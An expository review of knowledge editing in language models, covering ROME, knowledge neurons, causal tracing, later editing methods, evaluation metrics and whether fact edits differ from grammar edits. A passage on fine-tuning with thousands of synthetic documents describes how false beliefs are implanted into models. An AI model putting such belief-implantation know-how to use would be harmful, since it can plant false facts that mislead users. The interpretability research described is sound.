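# Whether editing a language model's knowledge differs from editing its linguistic patterns

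## How facts in a language model are edited and how edits are tested

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact but otherwise behaves the same. A language model learns facts from its training text, which contains errors and stops at a certain date. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct single facts.

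Experimenters usually insert false facts, because if a model starts to assert something that was not in its training data, the assertion must have come from the edit. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" before an edit and "Rome" after it. This change could mean that the edit replaced a stored fact, or that it redirected a strong tendency to produce one word after certain others.

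Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. On the paper's project page, they distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, because knowledge carries over from one context to another, and they hold that ROME changes knowledge in this sense. Niu and colleagues hold that it instead changes "token expression patterns", which are regularities in which tokens follow which. Both groups write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so an edit might change (Canada, capital, Ottawa) to (Canada, capital, Rome).

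### From tokens to predictions

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Canada is", the token "Ottawa" might receive a probability of 0.6 and every other token much less. To produce text, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. BERT, an older type of model, instead fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence. Both kinds of model output probabilities over tokens, and any knowledge that a model has about Canada has to be reflected in those probabilities.

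The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here i is the position, l the layer, a the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP layer. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the hidden state at "is" can include information the model computed at "Canada". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer", processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. After the last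 layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into next-token probabilities.

Weights are the entries of a model's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each input. Setting an activation to zero affects one run of the model, whereas changing the weights affects every later run.

### MLP layers as memories of keys and values

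MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out some constants, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector and f the nonlinear function. Each row of K is a "key" and the matching row of V is its "value". The layer compares x with every key, obtains a coefficient for each, and outputs the sum of the values weighted by those coefficients. It works like a lookup in which many entries respond at once, each to its own degree.

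To find out what the entries contain, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 training texts that gave it the highest coefficients. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more were semantic. One key responded to statements that something is part of a group, in wordings as different as "one of the team" and "among the top ten".

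They then converted each value vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the example that activated the corresponding key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A single entry seldom determines a layer's prediction. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry.

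On this account, a value represents which tokens tend to follow a pattern. That sounds more like a habit of word prediction than a record of a fact, although a key that responds to membership in a group across several wordings already goes beyond a habit about particular words. Niu and colleagues use the term "knowledge neuron thesis" for the further claim that facts are stored in MLP weights and can be changed there. The key-value reading has lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the same formula.

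### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the work on patterns to facts. They searched the 36,864 MLP neurons of a BERT model (12 layers of 3,072) for the few that account for a given answer, such as "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is __".

Their measure is an attribution score. Let w̄ be a neuron's ordinary activation on the prompt, and P(w) the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes that neuron at w. The score is

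Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

In practice they raise the neuron from zero to its ordinary value, w̄, in 20 steps, measure how steeply the probability responds at each step, and add up the responses to approximate an integral. The slope at w̄ alone could mislead, since it is almost zero when the neuron has already raised the probability as far as it can. If everything else stays fixed, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0). For example, if "Dublin" has probability 0.50 with the neuron and 0.42 without it, the neuron scores 0.08.

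Dai and colleagues select neurons using several prompts for the same fact. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score. They then retain only the neurons that more than 70% of the prompts have in common, adjusting that percentage in steps of five points until each relation averages between 2 and 5 neurons per fact. The result was an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which is small partly because they adjusted the percentage to reach that range.

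Dai and colleagues pooled varied prompts for each fact to discard neurons that carry syntactic or lexical information. They assumed that the prompts share little besides the fact. But all the prompts for a fact also contain the same subject name and have the same answer word, so pooling could also keep a neuron that merely links the word "Ireland" with the word "Dublin".

Setting the selected neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Neurons chosen by raw activation had almost no effect (suppressing them lowered the probability by 1.47%). These changes are relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.50 would drop to about 0.35 and may well remain the most probable.

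In web text, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 for sentences containing both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 for sentences containing only the subject. For Ireland and Dublin, activation was strongest for sentences calling Dublin the capital and largest city, and weakest for sentences mentioning it as a destination. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a response to the relation. However, only the strong examples contain the word "capital".

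They also tried to overwrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents that word) from the value vector of each selected neuron and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter records every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, and the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The last run repeats the corruption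 but restores one hidden state, at one position and one layer, to its clean value. If "Seattle" regains much of its probability, that hidden state carried information the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights) completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring hidden states just before the prediction helped, as expected. Unexpectedly, restoring them earlier, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, also helped, and a single restored state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP contributions at that position, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject when they process its last token, and that attention later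 copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had no measurable effect, so the MLP figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. The averages also conceal considerable variation between prompts, and in some the last subject token hardly mattered. In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the token "Madame" mattered most, which suggests that the prediction relied more on the French title than on a stored fact about her.

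Rewording the prompt can also change where tracing locates a fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris in GPT-2 XL with three prompts and found it at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are hand-picked cases from the demonstration of a software tool, but they fit a broader finding, reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that the traced location is a poor predictor of where an edit will succeed.

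### The ROME update

ROME changes W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat the whole vector of activations entering W as the key and the vector that W returns as the value, whereas Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as a separate key-value entry. Inserting (Canada, capital, Rome) requires a key k∗ that stands for Canada and a value v∗ that leads the model to output "Rome".

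The key k∗ is the average of the model's activations at the last token of "Canada" when the word follows each of 50 short random strings of text. This step does not use the relation.

An optimiser finds the value while the model's weights stay fixed. It searches for a vector that, when substituted for the layer's output at "Canada", makes "Rome" highly probable after "The capital of Canada is". A second term in the objective keeps the predictions after "Canada is a" close to those of the unedited model, so that the model still describes Canada as a country.

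The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The formula follows from least squares. Suppose W is the best fit that maps the layer's old keys K to their values V, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying W′k∗ = v∗ exactly. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation and writing C for KKᵀ gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. The constraint W′k∗ = v∗ then determines Λ. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

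### A worked example in two dimensions

In an example where keys and values have two numbers each, W and C are both the identity matrix, k∗ = (1, 0), and v∗ = (0, 1). Before the edit, W returns every key unchanged. The residual v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It leaves (0, 1) where it was. But it sends the key (0.8, 0.6), which nobody meant to edit, to (0, 1.4) instead of (0.8, 0.6). The general rule is

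W′k = Wk + s(k) · (v∗ − Wk∗), with s(k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The edit applies the same change to every key, scaled by s(k), which measures the key's similarity to k∗. The edited key has s = 1, the perpendicular key has s = 0, and the key (0.8, 0.6) has s = 0.8, so it receives four fifths of the change.

The matrix C is meant to limit such damage, but it protects keys that are common in the sample text by allowing larger changes to rare ones. Suppose the sample text had produced the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. C then gives more weight to the frequent key, whose share of the edit falls from 0.8 to about 0.19. The share of the rare key (0, 1) goes from 0 to about −1.02, and the new matrix sends that key to roughly (1.02, −0.02).

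An edit affects prompts whose hidden states are similar to the one it targeted. Whether those prompts are similar in meaning depends on how the model arranges its hidden states. Since k∗ represents "Canada" without any relation, a sentence about Canada's population will produce a similar key at the word "Canada", and the layer will add much the same vector there. Later layers then have to keep that vector from affecting the output.

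The search for v∗ maximises the probability of the token string "Rome" after one prompt, with some variation in the text before it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* likewise describes the method as optimising the probability of the new object given the subject and relation. The objective has no term for cities, governments or the embassies in Ottawa. The edit carries over to questions about them only if later layers also use the vector that makes "Rome" probable to answer those questions. This is possible, but it has to be tested.

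A single case counts against the idea that an edit replaces the stored fact. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL, and converted the hidden state after each layer into a ranking of tokens. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" led the ranking from layer 24. They argue that if the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

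When the denominator of the update is close to zero, the change to W becomes very large. Benz and colleagues observed this when they edited a model's location for China to Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the single token "China". After that one edit, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold.

### Which hidden states an update should reach

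*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) splits editing into a write problem and an address problem. The write problem is to find the vector that produces the new answer, which in ROME is v∗. The address problem is to decide which hidden states should receive that vector. In ROME, s(k) determines this by default, although it is not trained to distinguish a rewording of the edited question from a different question about the same subject.

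Li and colleagues give each edit an address vector and a threshold. The model compares the vector with the incoming hidden state, and the edit contributes nothing if their similarity is below the threshold. A key as close as (0.8, 0.6) could therefore receive the edit or be entirely unaffected. They train the address vectors on rewordings of the request, which should activate the edit, and on prompts about the same subject with another relation, which should not.

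To test the similarity that ROME relies on, they measured how well different scores separate in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raw activations reached 0.64 and the trained addresses reached 0.998. This suggests that closeness between raw activations is a weak guide to whether two prompts ask the same thing.

The complete system did less well with rephrased requests. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, it gave the new answer to between 95.5% and 99.9% of the original requests, but to only 21.7% to 47.2% of the rephrased ones. Its gates, which range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.860 for original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings, so most rephrasings never opened them. An address that separates questions well in a controlled comparison can still fail in use if the designers set its threshold high enough to protect unrelated answers.

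### Other ways of editing

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to large batches of facts and spreads the changes over several MLP layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT treats it as one more term in a least-squares problem. In the two-dimensional example, the one-layer formula from *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target.

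*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts each update to directions in which the keys to be preserved have no component (their null space), so the update has no effect on those keys. Long series of edits still do harm. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated additions to a weight matrix increase its overall magnitude and make it numerically unstable. AlphaEdit slows this process but does not prevent it.

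Fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't require locating where the model stores a fact. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the new fact for granted, and the developers continue training the target model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but it covers thousands of passages that present the fact in different words and with different consequences, whereas ROME's objective uses one short prompt. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model shifted towards the facts in its training documents even though it rated many of the documents as highly synthetic.

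The last family of methods puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) formally defines such an edit as an editing prompt, placed before the query, that makes the new object the most probable answer. The editing prompt normally contains worked examples. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort these into examples that state the new fact, examples that give it in answer to a reworded question, and examples of neighbouring facts that should stay the same. The old answer returns when the prompt is removed, so a successful edit of this kind can be weak evidence about what the model stores.

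### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers judge all these methods by three tests. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines the tests using an editing scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change.

- **Reliability**: the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Meng and colleagues call this efficacy.
- **Generality**: it also gives the new answer when the question comes in other words, for example "Canada's capital is" instead of "The capital of Canada is".
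- **Locality**: answers outside the scope stay as they were. The capital of France remains Paris. Some papers write "specificity".

Wang and colleagues' definition of generality includes answers that logically depend on the edited fact, while most papers test only paraphrases.

To measure all three, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. Each comes with two paraphrased prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to somewhere else, the neighbours might include the Louvre. An edit passes on reliability and generality when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and on locality when the old answer stays more probable for the neighbours. The table gives the pass rates that Meng and colleagues report for GPT-2 XL.

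| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning also changes the model's answers about neighbouring subjects to the new answer. Limiting the weight change prevents this, but the edit then fails on about half of the paraphrases. Only ROME does well on the edited fact, its paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. Generated text shows a similar pattern. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited model wrote about his work with a fellow physician, while the model edited with limited fine-tuning described his field as medicine or physics depending on the wording of the prompt.

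These results are the best evidence in the original paper that ROME does more than teach the model a phrase. However, the pass mark is lenient, because an edit passes even if the new answer has a probability of only 2% and the old one 1%. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities. For ROME, it shrinks from 97.9 points on the edited prompt to 62.7 on paraphrases, a drop that the scores of 100.0 and 96.4 hardly show. Li and colleagues applied a stricter criterion, an exact match in the generated answer, after a series of 839 CounterFact edits to one model. On Qwen3-8B, ROME reached 97.9% on the edited requests and 57.1% on rephrasings, with locality no higher than 20%. ROME's designers never meant it for long series of edits, so this test puts it at a disadvantage, but the comparison shows how much a score depends on the test conditions.

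Improving the result on one of the three tests can also lower the result on another. Wang and colleagues found that, when edits were placed in the prompt, examples of neighbouring facts protected those facts but made the edit more likely to fail. On the small model Llama-3.2-3B, their own system scored higher than the best earlier system on locality (63.4% compared with 41.0%) and reliability (91.1% compared with 87.1%), but slightly lower on generality (77.7% compared with 79.1%).

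The tests are also not specific to facts. Each compares the probabilities of strings, and a paraphrase is usually just a second template for the same relation. All three tests apply to any pair of competing continuations, including "this" and "these" before a noun, and Niu and colleagues have used the same editing methods to change this part of a model's grammar.

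## Where the line between fact and linguistic form is drawn

A sentence that states a fact also has a grammar, a wording and a style, and an edit could change any of these. To judge whether an edit changed a fact or only a pattern of words, we need to know how the two differ. The table shows variations of the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

| New sentence | What differs from the original |
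|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Rome. | Factual content |
| The capital of Canada are Ottawa. | Grammar |
| Canada's capital is Ottawa. | Wording |
| Canada's capital? Yeah, that's Ottawa. | Style, and with it the wording |

Factual content is what a sentence claims about the world. It can be true or false, and it stays the same when the sentence is translated. Grammar is a language's rules for word forms and word order. Wording is the choice and arrangement of words, and style is a consistent preference for certain wordings, such as informal ones.

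The phrase "linguistic patterns" can also refer to which words tend to occur together, which this list doesn't cover. For example, "toothache" often appears near "dentist", but this is neither a rule of grammar nor a claim about teeth. Niu and colleagues describe token expression patterns that are largely of this kind, and hold that these patterns match neither linguistic nor factual categories.

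### Formal and functional competence

Niu and colleagues treat grammar as part of formal competence and facts as part of functional competence, a distinction drawn in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which depends on capacities that are not specific to language.

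Formal competence includes phonology ("blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not), morphology ("Obama-less-ness" but not "Obama-ness-less"), the meanings of words, and syntax. Syntax requires the verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" to agree with "dogs", although "bedroom" is closer. Functional competence covers formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation modelling (keeping track of people and objects as a story unfolds), and social reasoning, such as working out what a speaker intends. Under this scheme, knowing the capital of Canada is world knowledge, while choosing between "those horses" and "that horses" is syntax.

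The main evidence for the distinction comes from studies of the human brain. Mahowald and colleagues describe a network of areas that responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and draw on their knowledge of the world. People with semantic dementia can speak but struggle with questions such as what colour pumpkins usually are, even when the questions are asked with pictures.

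*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that such cases do not show that language and thought develop separately in each person, and it rejects a sharp line between formal competence and the rest of cognition. *Large Language Models* (2023) considers the distinction useful whether or not one accepts that it has a basis in the brain. Classifying edits requires only that the distinction be useful. Whether a language model also processes the two kinds of task in different places is a separate empirical question.

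### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is a widely used English collection of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. Linguists wrote sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set, and the majority chose the intended answer in 96.4% of cases.

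A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but then both sentences in the pair are equally odd. Knowledge of the world should therefore affect both probabilities equally, so that any difference between them comes from grammar.

Warstadt and colleagues also tested a model based only on counts of word sequences up to five words long. It scored 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2 and 88.6% for individual human judges. On agreement between determiners and nouns, the counting model lost 35 points when an adjective came between the two words, as in "that nice man", while the neural models lost only 3 to 5. The neural models had therefore learned more about agreement than which words appear next to each other. Warstadt and colleagues still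 warn against treating a high score as proof of an abstract concept of number, and suggest further tests with invented words.

Niu and colleagues favor minimal pairs because they define an editing target precisely. They write grammar as a triple too, for example (horses, those, determiner-noun agreement), and the edit replaces "those" with "that". English grammar determines the wrong alternative, but the possible replacements for Ottawa are "seemingly endless", and an edit that succeeds with Rome, already a famous capital, might fail with a village in Peru. A factual edit should also change related facts. In an example from Mahowald and colleagues, a new president makes the previous one a past president but leaves most other facts unchanged, so someone has to decide which facts the edit should affect.

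This advantage has limits. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses minimal pairs for concepts as well as grammar, so the format is not specific to grammar. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. A minimal pair also specifies what the new output should be, but not how far the edit should extend. Whether a model edited to prefer "that horses" should also prefer "that tables" depends on whether the experimenter meant to change one phrase or a rule.

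### Hard cases

A rough test for separating facts from linguistic form is whether someone could have the knowledge without knowing English. A person who speaks only Japanese can know that Ottawa is Canada's capital, but not that "those horses" is correct English. Several examples from the literature are harder to classify.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks. It classifies "Roses are a type of", which the model should continue with "flower", as a formal task in lexical semantics, and "France, whose capital,", with the answer "Paris", as a functional task in world knowledge. The two tasks have much the same design. One measures how strongly the model prefers "flower" to "gem", the right answer for diamonds, and the other how strongly it prefers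 "Paris" to "Rome", the right answer for Italy. Someone editing the model could write the first as a fact triple, (rose, type of, flower), and use the editing method ROME to change "flower" to "gem".

Within semantics, Mahowald and colleagues assign the meanings of words and their combinations to formal competence, and general conceptual knowledge to functional competence. The rose sentence draws on both, because a Japanese speaker can know that roses are flowers without knowing the English word "flower". It is arguably closer to language than the sentence about France, because knowing that roses are flowers is part of learning the word "rose", while people may understand "France" perfectly well even if they don't know its capital.

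Hanna and colleagues include continuing "Maria said that" with "she" among the syntactic tasks in their overview, although their description of the data uses nouns such as "heroine". "Heroine" refers to a woman by its meaning, so a speaker who knows the word and the agreement rule can choose the pronoun. With "Maria", the speaker also needs to know that people with this name are usually women. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some BLiMP sets require such an association between names and gender. If an edit made a model write "Maria said that he", the edit might have damaged the agreement rule or changed what the model predicts about people called Maria. Testing the edited model on "The heroine said that" would help show which had happened.

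Niu and colleagues give the example of a model completing "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "dentist". The model could produce this answer because it has learned that dentists treat toothaches, or because the two words often occur together. These explanations are hard to separate, since the words occur together partly because dentists treat toothaches. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL also answered "dentist" when the sentence used "odontalgia", a medical term for toothache. This is only weak evidence that the model relies on more than a link between two common words, because the rest of the sentence or the fragment "odont" may also make "dentist" likely.

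The word "scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, and Niu and colleagues found that suppressing a neuron linked to plural determiners also made this word less probable. English grammar does not require a plural here, since "scattered rioting" is correct. The preference comes from the word's meaning, because scattering generally takes more than one thing. Niu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the neuron responds to co-occurrence instead of grammar. But Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence to include statistical regularities as well as rules, so a pattern can depart from the rules of grammar and still be part of formal competence.

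BLiMP contains a borderline case. It classes "The eye visited Irene" as unacceptable because the verb needs an animate subject. One could equally call the sentence grammatical but absurd, because eyes cannot visit people.

The list of competences does not cover edits that change only style. Suppose a model completes "The king died of" with "influenza". Changing this to "malaria" changes the alleged cause of death, while changing it to "flu" only makes the sentence less formal. Knowing that "flu" is the informal word is knowledge of English, but knowing when it is appropriate involves social reasoning. ROME would treat both edits alike, and the reliability test would count both as successful edits of a fact.

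### Quine's doubt about truths of meaning

Philosophers have long discussed the problem with roses and flowers. They call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, and synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts the analytic "Pediatricians are doctors" with the synthetic "Pediatricians are rich".

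Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that the belief in a fundamental division between analytic and synthetic truths is ill founded. A course handout, *Quine's Two Dogmas*, summarises his complaint that the best available account of analyticity is circular, running through meaning, synonymy, substitutability and necessity back to analyticity. "Pediatricians are doctors" seems analytic because "pediatrician" is synonymous with "doctor who treats children". One might say these expressions are synonymous because swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. But that could also hold of two expressions that happen to apply to the same things. To exclude such coincidences, one must say that the swap necessarily preserves truth, and the usual explanation of this necessity appeals to analyticity.

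In their reply, *In Defense of a Dogma*, Grice and Strawson separate the criticism that nobody has explained a distinction clearly from the criticism that no such distinction exists. Quine seems to make both, but the first does not establish the second. According to the Wikipedia article *Analytic–synthetic distinction*, they also argue that Quine's position would make it impossible to discuss whether a translation is correct. Their defence also relies on the fact that people largely agree on how to apply the distinction. Pigden, in *Two Dogmatists*, answers that such agreement does not prove a real difference, because people could also agree in applying one label to a collection of unlike cases.

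For knowledge editing, the dispute matters most when a test depends on two phrases meaning the same thing. Niu and colleagues require an edit about "toothache" to carry over to "tooth pain", and they mention truth-preserving substitution as a standard for paraphrase. If Quine is right, there may be no principled way to list every expression of one fact. An experimenter can instead use a set of phrases that competent speakers accept as interchangeable in the test sentences. The result then supports a claim about those phrases and others like them.

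Quine's doubts about dividing truths into two kinds have little bearing on a phrase like "those horses", which is neither true nor false. Even where the boundary between meaning and fact is blurred, there can be clear cases on each side. One of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues use begins "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", and the model should continue with "trults". It needs the plural rule but no facts about trults, because there are none. In contrast, if Canada moved its government to another city, people could learn this without learning anything new about English. An experiment that compares determiner agreement with capital cities therefore compares clear cases, while one that relies on pronouns after names, or on categories such as "flower", needs more care.

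### Four meanings of "distinguish"

Suppose the examples are clear. The question whether factual and linguistic edits can be distinguished still runs together four questions, which need different evidence.

1. Can the editor specify the target as a fact and not just as a string? A triple does not guarantee this, because (king, cause of death, flu) and (horses, those, determiner-noun agreement) have the same form as (Canada, capital, Rome). The editor would have to state which expressions and consequences belong to the new fact.
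2. Do facts and grammar use different parts of the model? This concerns the model's internal organisation before anyone edits it.
3. Does the edit reach all and only the expressions of the fact? This combines generality and locality, and extends them to expressions such as translations.
4. Does the edit leave grammar and style unchanged? A model might state the new fact everywhere and still write worse sentences, or write in a different tone.

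Different tests of whether an edit changes a model's knowledge can disagree about the same edit. Suppose a model uses entirely separate parts for facts and grammar. Its developers want only to make "Rome" follow "The capital of Canada is", and they change only weights in the factual part. Afterwards the model gives "Rome" for this prompt and for "The largest city in Canada is", but it still answers "Ottawa" when asked the original question in French. Its grammar and style are unchanged. This counts as a knowledge edit if the test is which weights changed or whether grammar and style stayed the same, but not if the test is what the developers intended or whether the new answer appears for the right prompts.

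In a second model, facts and grammar share most of their neurons but use them in different combinations. The developers write down what the new fact implies and train the model on thousands of encyclopedia articles that assume the fact is true. The model now treats Rome as Canada's capital in every wording and language, and its answers about other subjects stay correct. Its grammar is intact, but it answers casual questions in the tone of an encyclopedia. The answers for this model are yes, no, yes, and, on the last question, yes for grammar and no for style.

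The first model processes facts and grammar in separate parts, yet its factual edit is poor. The second uses the same parts for both, and its factual edit is thorough. Evidence about where a model processes facts and grammar therefore does not show how far an edit will reach, and a successful edit does not show whether the parts are separate.

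## Changing a model's grammar with fact-editing methods

Niu and colleagues tested the knowledge neuron thesis on agreement between words, which is clearly a matter of linguistic form. If methods that supposedly find and change stored facts work equally well on agreement, their success with facts is weaker evidence that MLP layers store facts. Niu and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic test of the thesis on grammar.

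They took three kinds of agreement from the BLiMP collection of minimal pairs: between determiners and nouns, between subjects and verbs ("the dress crumples"), and between pronouns and the nouns they refer back to ("Many teenagers were helping themselves"). They searched for neurons in BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

### The search for number neurons

In the main experiment, BERT fills in the determiner in sentences such as "Carl cures __ horses". The BLiMP set contains 283 combinations of determiner and noun. Niu and colleagues placed each combination in all 1,000 sentences of the set, so that the context varied while a pair such as "those horses" stayed the same. They applied Dai and colleagues' attribution score with the same thresholds. Dai and colleagues had on average fewer than nine templates for each factual relation, whereas with 1,000 contexts, a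 neuron that responds to an incidental word elsewhere in the sentence is unlikely to be selected.

The search identified one neuron in the tenth of BERT's twelve layers for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another in the eleventh layer for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% with "that", and none with "these" or "those". (An appendix gives 88% and 81% instead.) The search found the same two neurons for irregular nouns and for phrases with an adjective in the middle, such as "these gray books", so they respond to more than pairs of adjacent words.

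However, the search found neither neuron when BERT had to predict the noun instead of the determiner. For sentences like "Craig explored that grocery __", where the noun has to match "that", it returned a much longer list of other neurons. A neuron that represented the agreement rule should affect predictions of both the determiner and the noun. These two seem to help BERT choose a singular or plural determiner, which is only part of the rule.

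The result of one neuron for each grammatical number also depends partly on selection by hand. A neuron in the last layer had high scores in 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% of those with "that", more than the singular neuron in the same appendix table. Niu and colleagues excluded it because it also had high scores in 3% of the combinations with "these", and because suppressing it did not affect singular words specifically. Another neuron had high scores in more than 80% of the combinations with "that" but rarely or never with the other three determiners, so it seems specific to a single word.

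### What suppressing the neurons changed

To test whether the two neurons affect grammatical number, Niu and colleagues set each one's activation to zero and measured how the probabilities of 24 words that can precede a noun changed. Suppressing the plural neuron made all the plural modifiers less probable and most of the singular ones more probable. The probabilities of words that go with either number, such as "the" and "my", changed little. The effect extended to "several", "various" and "multiple", which had not been used to find the neuron.

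"Scattered", which does not grammatically require a plural, also became less probable, and "any", "all", "unified", "unique", "single" and "sole" showed a similar but smaller bias. Niu and colleagues point out that phrases such as "sole breadwinners" are correct but uncommon, and conclude that only how often words occur together can fully explain the pattern. But a neuron that responded to the idea of several things would affect "scattered" in much the same way. Separating the two explanations would require testing words that often precede plural nouns for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

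Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, opposite effect, and "unique", "single" and "sole" did not follow the pattern. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT recognises plurals more easily because its tokeniser often splits off the plural ending as a separate token.

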